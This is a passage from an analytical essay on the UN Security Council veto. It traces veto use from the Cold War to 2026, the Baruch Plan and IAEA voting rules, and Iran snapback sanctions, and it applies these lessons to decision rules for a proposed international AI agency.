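The Assembly's record supports the same conclusion. In May 1951 it recommended an embargo on arms and strategic goods for Communist China, which was fighting UN forces in Korea. But it recommended no sanctions over Hungary, Afghanistan or Ukraine. When the United States cut its grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980, Argentina increased its own.

The veto mattered more when it protected a weaker country. Britain, France and the United States jointly vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and its occupation of Namibia between 1974 and 1981. One, in October 1974, would have recommended expelling South Africa from the UN. Four others, all vetoed on one day in April 1981, would have ordered sanctions. All ten had enough votes to pass, since a permanent member's negative vote counts as a veto only if the draft would otherwise have been adopted.

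Without the veto, the Council would very likely have expelled South Africa in 1974 and might well have ordered broad sanctions by 1981. Voting for a draft that is sure to be vetoed carries little risk, and some members might have hesitated if the sanctions had been about to take effect. But African governments had wanted sanctions for years, and no member feared war with South Africa.

The sanctions might not have worked even if they had passed. The three governments that vetoed them were among South Africa's main trading partners and would have had to enforce them. In 1968 the Council had ordered full economic sanctions on Southern Rhodesia with American support, but in 1971 the US Congress passed a law that let American companies import Rhodesian chrome anyway. The three governments were unlikely to enforce an embargo they had opposed more strictly than the United States had enforced one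 it had voted for.

In January 1980, the Soviet Union similarly vetoed sanctions that the United States had requested against Iran for holding American diplomats hostage. The United States and its allies imposed their own sanctions.

Gaza lies somewhere between the great-power cases and South Africa. A majority of the Council would have demanded a ceasefire as early as the autumn of 2023. In March 2024 the United States abstained and the Council demanded an immediate ceasefire for Ramadan, but the demand by itself achieved little and the fighting went on. The truce of October 2025 came out of mediation by the United States, which had cast the vetoes and had more influence over Israel than any other outside government. Without a veto the Council could have ordered an arms embargo, but the United States was Israel's chief supplier and would probably have ignored it.

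### The same rule after the Cold War

The voting rule alone does not explain the Council's paralysis before 1990, because the average number of resolutions rose from about 15 a year before then to about 60 a year since, with no change to Article 27. The Council adopted 646 resolutions in the 44 years from 1946 to 1989, and 638 in the following ten. By 30 January 2026 it had reached number 2,815, according to the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations Security Council voting data* (2026).

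The number of vetoes fell at the same time. Security Council Report counts ten vetoed drafts in the 1990s, the fewest of any decade. Its figures imply that the permanent members vetoed about 193 proposals before 1990, or three for every ten resolutions the Council adopted. Between 1990 and the end of 2025 they vetoed 71, or one for every thirty adopted.

The Council also began to use enforcement powers it had rarely used before. It set up only two sanctions regimes during the Cold War, against Southern Rhodesia and South Africa, but has set up more than two dozen since. In November 1990 it authorized states to use force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, with the Soviet Union voting in favor and China abstaining.

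The main change was in relations among the great powers. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted good relations with the West, and for some years afterwards Russia was too weak, and China too cautious, to resist the United States often. The Soviet Union and then Russia cast no vetoes between February 1984 and May 1993.

The comparison has limits, because more civil wars came before the Council in the 1990s and many of its resolutions only renew the mandate of an existing mission. The number of resolutions also doesn't measure success. The Council met repeatedly about Bosnia and still failed to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica in 1995.

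The veto was still partly to blame, because it turned disagreement among the great powers into deadlock, though it made no difference when they agreed. A majority rule would have let the Council pass more resolutions during the Cold War, but the cases above suggest that resolutions against a great power would have been hard to enforce.

The rivalry has since returned. Permanent members cast 36 vetoes in the 25 years from 1990 to 2014 and 47 in the next ten, many of them by Russia on the civil war in Syria. In 2024 they blocked seven drafts, the most since 1986. In February 2026 American and Israeli strikes on Iran started a war, and on 7 April China and Russia vetoed a resolution encouraging states to coordinate the protection of shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The vote was 11 to 2 with two abstentions (Reuters, *China and Russia veto U.N. resolution on protecting Hormuz shipping*, 2026).

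A veto usually leaves things as they are, but vetoing the renewal of a UN mission can end it, because the mission closes when its mandate runs out. This happened in Western Sahara, which Morocco controls and an independence movement, the Polisario Front, also claims. The UN had kept a mission there since 1991 to monitor a ceasefire and prepare a referendum. The United States proposed closing the mission in April 2027 and supporting Moroccan sovereignty. Russia vetoed the proposal, which had eleven votes in favor, according to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026). Russia's own draft also failed, and the mandate expired the next day, according to Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*. Russia's veto thus helped close the mission six months earlier than the United States had proposed.

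### How practice changed without an amendment

The text of Article 27 has hardly changed since 1945, but the Council and the Assembly have altered how it works.

The most useful change concerns abstention by a permanent member, which would block a decision under a literal reading of Article 27. In April 1946 the Soviet Union disliked a proposal to study the Franco government in Spain but did not want to block it, so Gromyko abstained. He asked the other members not to treat this as a precedent, but they did. In March 1949 Britain abstained on the admission of Israel, and the Council still sent its recommendation to the Assembly.

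In 1971 the International Court of Justice held that a permanent member's abstention does not block a Council decision. South Africa had argued that the Council's request for the Court's opinion on Namibia was invalid because two permanent members had abstained, but the Court found that members had long accepted decisions made this way. Abstaining lets a permanent member show disapproval without taking the blame for a veto, as China did over Kuwait and the United States did over Gaza in March 2024. The Council had applied the same idea to absent members in 1950, when it made decisions while the Soviet Union stayed away.

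By contrast, the rule that members must abstain from voting on their own disputes fell out of use. Accepting it had been the Soviet Union's main concession at Yalta, and members observed it for a few years. Security Council Report lists eight such abstentions between 1946 and 1951: four by India, three by Britain and one by Egypt. It also cites a legal scholar who found sixteen breaches between 1952 and 1990. The last member to abstain and cite the rule was Argentina, in June 1960, when the Council discussed Israel's abduction of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires.

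The rule weakened partly because the Charter never defined what counts as a dispute or who is a party to it, questions that Stettinius had left open at Yalta. Members also often leave unclear whether a resolution belongs to Chapter VI, where the rule applies, or to Chapter VII, where it does not. The permanent members also have little reason to enforce the rule on one another. When Russia vetoed a draft resolution in March 2014 that rejected its planned referendum in Crimea, no Council member objected that Russia should have abstained. Thirteen members had voted in favor and China had abstained, so the resolution would have passed if Russia had abstained too.

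In the Pact for the Future, a declaration of September 2024, world leaders called for full compliance with the abstention rule. Nine delegations from outside the Council, some speaking for groups of states, repeated the call in a Council debate in November 2025, but no Council member did. Even if Russia obeyed the rule, it could still veto sanctions on itself.

The Assembly made a larger change on 3 November 1950, when it adopted "Uniting for Peace". The United States sponsored the resolution because Malik had returned to the Council and was vetoing resolutions on Korea. If a lack of unanimity among the permanent members keeps the Council from acting against a threat to peace, the resolution allows the Assembly to take up the matter at once and recommend collective measures, including armed force. The Assembly can meet in an emergency session within 24 hours. The Council can call such a session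 by a procedural vote, which cannot be vetoed, and has done so eight times.

The Soviet Union called the resolution illegal but voted to use it in 1956. On 30 October that year, the day after Israel invaded Egypt, Britain and France vetoed two drafts calling for an Israeli withdrawal. They had secretly planned the attack with Israel and were about to join it. The next day the Council sent the matter to the Assembly under the resolution, over British and French objections. The Assembly called for a ceasefire by 64 votes to 5 and within days created a UN force to supervise it. British and French troops had left by Christmas.

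The Council sent the Hungarian question to the Assembly in the same way and in the same week, but the Assembly's demands achieved nothing. Britain had needed American help to defend the pound and replace lost oil supplies, and the United States refused that help until Britain agreed to withdraw. No government had comparable leverage over the Soviet Union. Uniting for Peace let the UN get around a veto, but the Assembly's demands worked only when another great power applied pressure.

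Since then the Assembly has become less dependent on the procedure. It now meets throughout the year and regularly discusses matters that are also before the Council, despite the limit in Article 12. In 2016, with the Council deadlocked over Syria, the Assembly set up a body to collect evidence of war crimes there. In November 2022 it recommended a register of the damage Russia had done in Ukraine, and the Council of Europe created one six months later. After the veto on Western Sahara, *Beyond the Veto* (Gaston 2026) pointed to precedents for the Assembly to step in when a veto ends a peace operation.

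In the most recent change, on 26 April 2022, two months after the invasion of Ukraine, the General Assembly adopted a proposal by Liechtenstein without a vote. It decided to hold a debate within ten working days of every veto, unless it is already meeting in emergency session on the same subject. The United States, Britain and France were among the 83 sponsors. The rule affected them little, because Britain and France had not cast a veto for over thirty years and the Assembly already discussed most American vetoes in its emergency session on the Palestinian territories.

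The vetoing state speaks early in the debate. It need not explain itself, but every vetoing state had done so by early 2026. After the Hormuz veto, China's ambassador said that Council resolutions must not give "a veneer of legitimacy for unauthorised military operations", according to UNifeed's *UN / STRAIT OF HORMUZ VETO* (2026). Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that on 1 October the Assembly debated China and Russia's veto of a panel of experts to monitor sanctions on Iran. The Assembly had held fifteen such debates when it met on Western Sahara on 10 November, according to Moutawakil's *L’Assemblée générale de l’ONU se penche sur le veto russe* (2026).

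The debates give smaller states a chance to speak, but vetoes have not become rarer. The permanent members blocked more drafts in 2024 than in any other year since the rule requiring the debates began, though no one knows how many they would have blocked without it.

### Reform proposals in 2025 and 2026

Member states have been negotiating Council reform in a General Assembly forum since 2009. In the Pact for the Future they promised to "intensify" their efforts on the veto, including talks on limiting its scope and use, but their positions are far apart. Some want to abolish the veto. The African Union would like that too, but insists that as long as the veto exists, any new permanent members must have it. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, which all want permanent seats, have offered to go without a veto for the first fifteen years. Any of these changes would need a Charter amendment, which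 all five permanent members would have to ratify.

Most current proposals therefore ask the five permanent members to restrain themselves. Since 2015, France and Mexico have sponsored a declaration that asks them not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states support it. A code of conduct from the same year has 130 supporters, who pledge that, when on the Council, they will not vote against a "credible" draft resolution (the word was included at Britain's request) to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. France and Britain have signed the code, but the United States, Russia and China, the only permanent members that still cast vetoes, have signed neither text.

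In September 2025 the General Assembly called on states to avoid "measures impeding action" against atrocities. According to Security Council Report, many delegations had wanted the text to name the veto, but some permanent members objected. The same month Slovenia's president proposed asking the International Court of Justice whether a permanent member may lawfully use its veto in cases of genocide and crimes against humanity. Other suggestions include asking the Court what the rule on abstaining in one's own disputes requires, and keeping a public record of veto threats. All of these steps can go ahead without amending the Charter, but permanent members would still be able to vote no.

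In October 2026 Russia's deputy ambassador, Anna Evstigneeva, objected to attempts to present the veto as a defect of the system. According to РАПСИ's *Вето в СБ выступает механизмом учета позиций сторон* (2026), she said that the founders included the veto so that the Council would take account of the permanent members' positions, and that it had become a guarantee against new global threats.

### The choice of a Secretary-General in 2026

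The veto applies to the choice of Secretary-General as well as to decisions about wars. To be recommended to the General Assembly, a candidate needs nine votes in the Council and no veto. António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. On 30 November the Council held its tenth straw poll on his successor, in which members secretly marked each candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". The permanent members used red ballots so that everyone could see whether a veto was likely.

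ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives the leaked results for the four leading candidates:

| | Encourage | Discourage | Discouraged by permanent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

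Without a veto, Grynspan would have had two more votes than she needed. Nusseibeh had only one permanent member against her, the fewest of any candidate, but she was one vote short of nine. Even if that member dropped its opposition, she would still need another supporter.

By 4 December the Council had not agreed on anyone. In 1950, when a Soviet veto blocked a second term for Trygve Lie, the Assembly extended his term by three years. This time the UN has not said what it will do if the post is vacant on 1 January. Some diplomats expect one of the under-secretaries-general to run the organization until the Council can agree.

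## Soviet membership with and without a veto: atomic energy, 1946 and 1957

Two attempts to control atomic energy help show which powers Moscow would let a majority hold. In 1946 it rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under an international authority, partly because the plan would have removed the veto over punishments. In 1957 it helped found the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), where no member has a veto.

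### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. Its members were Canada and the eleven members of the Security Council. On 14 June the American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented his government's plan. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs.

In his speech *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. Besides carrying out inspections, it would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that made dangerous quantities of bomb material, and own what those plants produced. It alone could do research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could still run research reactors and do other less dangerous work under license. Baruch thought this would make inspection easier, because inspectors who found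 anyone else running a dangerous plant would know at once that it was illegal.

Much of this came from a report that groups led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had written that spring. Baruch added a demand that the treaty fix severe and certain penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants, and he said there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". His main reason was that a government that seized a plant might build a bomb within a year, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which he thought left too little time for a long debate.

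*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, found that the Acheson and Lilienthal groups had unanimously opposed sanctions. They saw their own scheme as a warning device. If a government seized a plant, the others would have about a year to respond, by war if necessary. General Dwight Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz also doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, but Truman approved them.

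The doubters had a good case. A later American memorandum pointed out that Article 51 of the Charter already let states defend themselves against an atomic attack, and suggested that the treaty might count some preparations for such an attack as an "armed attack". On that reading, the other powers could fight a great power for building bombs even without a Council vote. Removing the veto would have made more difference to trade sanctions and to cases involving small states that a great power wanted to protect.

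The proposal also reversed the position the United States had defended at San Francisco a year earlier, though only for atomic energy. Washington gave up little by this, because it usually had a majority in the Council.

### The Soviet reply and the vote of December 1946

Gromyko answered on 19 June with a draft treaty that banned the production and use of atomic weapons. According to a US government summary posted online by the advocacy group ICAAD, the treaty would have required governments to destroy their stocks within three months of ratification, and the Council's veto would have applied to any control system.

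Only the United States had stocks to destroy, and the draft set up no inspectors to check that nobody else was building bombs. Baruch's plan similarly favored his own side. The authority would first survey uranium and thorium around the world, including in the Soviet Union, while the United States would give up its plants and bombs in later stages, for which he set no dates.

The Soviet position softened that autumn. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables from Stalin's papers. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that the Soviet case looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov suggested calling for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed two days later. Molotov and Gromyko also accepted that such bodies could take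 some decisions by majority vote, but they would not give up the veto over punishment.

On 30 December the commission adopted a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko asked the commission that day to remove the veto clause and to start work at once on a treaty banning atomic weapons. A US Energy Department history, OSTI's *international control*, attributes the Soviet abstention to the plan's failure to prohibit the bomb. Kihss (1946), in the newspaper report *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, was therefore wrong to call the veto over punishments "the only major item of divergence".

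Gromyko made his case to the Security Council on 14 February 1947 (UN Security Council, *106th meeting*, 1947). He said that governments had banned poison gas, so they could ban atomic weapons without waiting for a complete control system. Everyone agreed that violators deserved punishment, he said, but the Council should punish them under the Charter's unanimity rule. Dropping that rule would assume from the start that the great powers might cheat, and would "sow seeds of suspicion" among them. He had made much the same argument to Pasvolsky in January 1945, but it was weaker now because he had accepted inspection, which also assumes that somebody might cheat.

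The UN Atomic Energy Commission could only make recommendations, and the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council. In March 1947 the Council sent the problem back to the commission, which reported in May 1948 that it had reached a stalemate.

### The veto and the order of disarmament

Even if Baruch had not challenged the veto, his plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit foreign managers, hand over its uranium and stop building a bomb while the United States kept its bombs. The commission would have decided when each stage of the transition was complete, and ten of its twelve members had just voted for the American plan. The dispute over the order of disarmament was therefore partly about voting, because Moscow would have had to trust a majority friendly to Washington to decide when the United States had to disarm.

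If Moscow had instead given up the veto over punishment, the United States would still have refused to destroy its bombs before inspection was working. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until the United States was sure nobody else could arm. The country had sent most of its wartime army home and relied on the bomb to balance the much larger Soviet forces.

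The Soviets later offered to let the ban and the controls take effect at the same time, according to a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand. This partly met the American objection about their order, but produced no agreement. The majority still wanted an international authority to own the dangerous plants, while the Soviet Union wanted governments to keep them and accept periodic inspection.

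Stalin may not have wanted an agreement on any terms. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash program to build an atomic bomb, and his scientists tested one four years later. Holloway quotes Gromyko's judgment that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". Gromyko was well placed to know, though he was recalling the matter some forty years after the talks.

The veto was therefore an obstacle, but probably not the decisive one. Its main effect may have been to give Moscow an easier argument. Wu cites Bernhard Bechhoefer, an American diplomat, who thought Baruch's clause let the Soviets oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", since they could defend the Charter instead of explaining their objections to the controls. She also criticizes Baruch for failing to explore the Soviet offer of majority voting inside the control body, which she dates to 1947. But Gromyko stated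 the offer to the commission on 30 December 1946 and Baruch resigned on 4 January 1947, so he had only a few days to respond, though his successors had much longer.

### A founding member without a veto

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) describes the negotiations, in which both men had worked for the American side. Moscow at first complained that the proposal did nothing about nuclear weapons, but in September 1954 it agreed to treat the two subjects separately. In April 1955 the United States said it would go ahead with or without the Soviet Union. By July Moscow was ready to take part, and it offered the future agency 50 kilograms of nuclear material.

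That October the Soviet government asked for changes to the American draft. It wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to have permanent seats on the agency's board, financial decisions to require a three-quarters majority, and inspectors to show "due regard to the sovereign rights" of the countries they visited. Bechhoefer and Stein's summary of these requests lists no request for a veto. The first American outline, in 1954, had itself suggested "special voting privileges" for the main contributors on matters such as the allocation of nuclear material. The negotiators also considered weighting votes by contributions but gave up the idea, largely because they could not easily compare the value of different materials.

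The Soviet Union got neither the permanent seats nor the three-quarters majority, but it still supported the result. At the 1956 conference, its delegate urged the others to accept the board as drafted. The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, took effect on 29 July 1957.

Moscow could safely join without a veto because the IAEA had so little power over it. A member had to pay its share of the budget and was encouraged to share information. Most other duties arose only when a state accepted the agency's help or asked for its inspections, and Bechhoefer and Stein did not expect the Soviet Union to need any help. Baruch's authority would have owned the most important Soviet plants, but the IAEA could not inspect them without Soviet consent.

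The two cases also differ because by 1957 Stalin was dead and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, which the new agency would not restrict. The Soviet decision to join therefore does not show that Stalin would have accepted the same terms in 1946.

### Reserved seats and majority votes

The IAEA's General Conference includes every member and meets once a year. A smaller Board of Governors makes most of the decisions. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, traces the long argument over who should sit on it. The board of 1957 had 23 seats:

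- five for the countries most advanced in atomic technology, then the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada
- five for the most advanced country in each region that those five did not represent
- two for producers of uranium and similar materials
- one for a supplier of technical assistance
- ten for countries elected by the General Conference

The outgoing board chose the members for the first thirteen seats, so the five leading countries could expect to stay on as long as they kept their technical lead. Israel complained that no major international organization chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method". India's delegate feared that a few industrial countries would dominate the board and create "a colonial situation" in the atomic age.

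The board has since grown to 35 members. Thirteen seats are reserved and 22 are elected, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of possible models for AI agreements.

A country with a reserved seat on the board can take part in its discussions but cannot block a decision alone. Each board member has one vote, according to the English text of the Statute in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974). Decisions on the size of the budget require two-thirds of those present and voting, and almost all others require a simple majority. If all 23 members of the first board voted, a budget needed 16 votes, so eight members could block it. Under the three-quarters rule that Moscow had wanted, a budget would have needed 18 votes and six members could have blocked it, so the Soviet Union would still have needed allies.

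The IAEA's General Conference decides financial questions, amendments and the suspension of members by a two-thirds majority. An amendment binds every member once two-thirds of them have also ratified it, though a member that rejects it may leave the agency. The Soviet Union could not have blocked an amendment on its own, although it could block one to the UN Charter.

Moscow lost votes at the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1961 it opposed the appointment of Sigvard Eklund, a Swede, as Director General and was outvoted. The Soviet Union remained a member, and Eklund held the post for twenty years.

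### Iran and the return of the veto

If a country breaks the inspection rules, Article XII of the Statute requires the board to report it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The board can cut off the agency's help, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent offender. But the Security Council decides on binding sanctions, and the veto applies there. Gromyko had offered a similar division in December 1946, with majority votes inside the control body and great-power unanimity on punishment.

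Iran's case shows how the IAEA's board makes decisions without a veto. As a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, Iran had promised not to build nuclear weapons and had to let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear material. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in Iran. In September 2005 the board voted 22 to 1 to find that Iran had broken its obligations, with Russia and China among the twelve members that abstained. On 4 February 2006 it voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted in favor, but the resolution would still have passed by 25 to 5 if they had voted against it.

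Either Russia or China could have vetoed the Security Council's measures against Iran's nuclear program. In July 2006 the Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, which can produce fuel for power plants or, if taken further, material for bombs. It imposed its first sanctions that December and added more in 2007, 2008 and 2010. Russia and China voted for every round, but they bargained over the terms first. The December 2006 sanctions, for example, exempted the nuclear power plant that Russia was building for Iran at Bushehr.

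### The reversed default of 2015

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in an agreement with the five permanent members and Germany. In return it wanted the sanctions lifted. This created a problem for the Western governments, because if the Council lifted the sanctions and Iran then broke the agreement, Russia or China could veto any attempt to reimpose them.

Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015, solved the problem by changing what the Council would vote on. Any party to the agreement could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance" by another. Unless the Council then adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted, the sanctions in its earlier resolutions would return automatically, which diplomats called "snapback".

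Resolution 2231 used a reversed default, a rule under which a measure takes effect unless members vote to stop it, so a veto cannot block it. A veto would normally have protected Iran from new sanctions, but under this rule it could only help bring the old ones back, because it would defeat the resolution that Iran needed.

Russia and China agreed in advance to give up their power to protect Iran from these sanctions, but this was much less than Baruch had asked of Stalin. Baruch's plan would have permanently removed the veto over punishments that might include war and might be directed at the Soviet Union itself. Resolution 2231 covered only Iran, which had no veto, and sanctions that Russia and China had already voted for, and it was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

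The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Wasil and colleagues recount that Iran at first kept to the limits, then gradually abandoned them. In August 2020 the United States tried to use snapback, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members rejected this argument, and the Council took no action. The United States declared that the UN sanctions were back, but almost no other government applied them. Snapback could get around a veto, but it still depended on other governments accepting a country's right to invoke it.

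### The return of sanctions in September 2025

By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, far above the agreement's limit of 3.67 percent and fairly close to weapons grade. On 12 June the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with eleven abstentions, with Russia and China voting against. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency.

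Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August that Iran was not keeping to the agreement. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but the two sides did not reach a deal.

On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted in favor, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to allow six more months failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

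Each proposal fell five votes short of the required nine, so no veto was needed to defeat it. The reversed default still decided the outcome, because if the Western governments had needed a new resolution to impose the sanctions, Russia or China could have vetoed it, even though the nine members on the Western side were just enough to pass it.

Russia and China called the notification invalid. They argued that the three European governments had skipped the agreement's dispute procedure and broken their own promises, and so had lost the right to complain about Iran. The Europeans replied that they had begun the dispute procedure in January 2020. The complaint about broken promises had some basis, because in October 2023 the Europeans had kept sanctions that they were due to lift. But the resolution's text supports the European reading. It required only that a participant in the agreement believe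 there had been a serious breach, and the Europeans, unlike the United States in 2020, had never left the agreement.

Russia and China did not accept that the sanctions were back in force, and on 18 October they joined Iran in declaring that Resolution 2231 had expired. China was buying most of Iran's exported oil, so its refusal considerably weakened the pressure on Iran. The reversed default had restored the old sanctions without Russian or Chinese votes. But creating a new panel of experts to monitor them required an ordinary Council decision, which the two countries vetoed in September 2026.

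## Decision rules for an international AI agency

In the 1940s and 1950s governments had to choose voting rules for the control of atomic energy, and they may soon have to do the same for artificial intelligence (AI). At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Secretary-General Guterres asked UN members to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that governments needed common methods to evaluate and verify the risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails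 for AI* (2026). He did not say which body would make decisions or how it would vote.

### What exists so far

No international agency can order a government or a company to stop training an AI system. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed AI diplomacy up to mid-2025 and found that states were the main decision-makers but had mostly made non-binding commitments. In September 2026 President Trump brought together top executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The Security Council could in principle impose sanctions over an AI program that it judged a threat to peace, but the United States and China could each veto them.

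China has gone furthest toward founding an AI organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists several of the signatories. By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to the business news site Yicai. On 6 November China became the first country to ratify the agreement, by a decision of its legislature. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

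Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has analyzed the agreement. The organization will deal only with civilian AI, and will mainly share technology, build skills and coordinate standards. A council of all members decides by consensus. If consensus is impossible, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. With 29 members, the quorum would be 20, and 14 of those 20 could pass a decision. Magliveras gives 13 instead of 14, but 13 is just short of two-thirds of 20. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and 18 votes would be enough.

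Magliveras mentions no veto for China or anyone else. The organization will have few powers to use against a member, and any member can leave with a year's notice, so China gave up little by accepting the lack of a veto. Moscow similarly gave up little when it joined the IAEA.

### The draft treaty of November 2025

A much more ambitious proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans at every mental task until they know how to do so safely.

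The treaty would create an Executive Council, with only the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body under a Director-General. The treaty would limit training runs, the computations that produce an AI model, by the number of arithmetic operations they use. Runs of more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, which is a low limit because the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already needed about four times as many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need permission, and smaller ones would not.

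The council's "proactive" decisions require consensus, and each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. The draft has no separate voting rule for findings of breach, so consensus presumably applies to them too.

| Decision | Whose agreement it needs | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Start a run between the two limits | American and Chinese inspectors | The run does not start |
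| Pause a run that shows worrying behavior | The technical body, unless either government vetoes | The run continues |
| Tighten a limit in an emergency | The Director-General for 30 days, then both governments | The old limit returns |
| Inspect a suspected secret site | Both governments | No inspection |
| Find a breach or call for sanctions | Both governments | No finding or sanctions |
| Amend the treaty | Both governments | The treaty stays the same |

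The articles on the council, inspections and disputes do not require a member to abstain from voting on its own case. In this respect the draft protects its two leading members more than the Yalta formula protected the Soviet Union.

### Voting when members can leave

The draft's reliance on consensus is reasonable, because a majority cannot easily bind a state that is free to leave. The economists Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli modelled this problem in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2006). In their model, governments vote repeatedly on joint actions, and no outside authority can make the losers comply. A government that loses a vote weighs the burden of complying now against the future cooperation it would lose by refusing.

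Suppose a member values the agency at 2 a year, after allowing for the votes it expects to lose, and counts each year as worth 90 percent of the year before. Its future membership is then worth 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 18. It will obey a ruling that makes it worse off by 15 but leave over one that makes it worse off by 25.

Requiring a larger majority does not solve this problem, because although governments lose votes less often, complying after a loss harms them just as much. In the basic model, the voting rule that is best for members on average also gives them the most to lose by leaving. If governments that lose votes would not comply even under that rule, no other majority rule would make them comply. Unanimity is then the best rule left, because no government has to carry out a decision it opposed. However, it blocks many decisions that would have helped most members.

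Majority voting may fail for AI. An order to stop a leading AI program could impose a very large loss on a member. A government might also care little about future cooperation if it believed that the next few years would decide who leads in AI. If the member in the example valued each year half as much as the year before, future cooperation would be worth 2 to it instead of 18, and it would leave over almost any serious ruling.

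### The price of bringing a state in

A state may also refuse to join. Suppose it would gain 10 from membership, but sees a 20 percent chance of a ruling that would make it lose 60, perhaps by closing its largest data centers. Its expected gain is 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −2, so it stays out. With a veto, it could block that ruling. The other founders would have vetoes too, and would block some useful decisions, which would reduce the value of membership from 10 to 6. That is still better than staying out, so the state joins.

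Whether the other members should accept this bargain depends on how much they need the state. Suppose the agency is worth 12 to them without the state, 18 if the state joins with a veto, and 30 if it joins without one. They should grant the veto if they have no other way to bring the state in, because 18 is more than 12. But if vetoes would weaken the agency so much that it was worth only 8 to them, they should go ahead without the state.

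The state may be bluffing. If it would join without a veto with probability *p*, refusing the veto has an expected value of 30*p* + 12(1 − *p*) to the others. When *p* is below one-third, this is less than the 18 they get by granting the veto, so they should grant it. Stalin was very unlikely to join without a veto over sanctions and force, but considerably more likely to join without one over mediation. It can therefore make sense to give the same state a veto over some decisions and not others.

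The others may also be able to offer a smaller concession than a veto. The state in the example would join if the chance of the harmful ruling were below one in six, or if the loss from it were below 50. A supermajority rule that halved the chance to 10 percent would leave the state with an expected gain of 4, if its other benefits stayed the same. It would ask for the veto, which is worth 6, but it should accept the supermajority rule if the others refused to grant the veto.

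This example assumes that the state would obey the ruling once it had joined. If it could leave instead and lose 15, its expected gain would be 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 7, and it would join without a veto. The others would then have a member that leaves as soon as the agency rules against it. The draft treaty tries to prevent this by increasing what a state loses if it leaves. The state must give a year's notice and, under supervision, hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

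### Admission and technical standards

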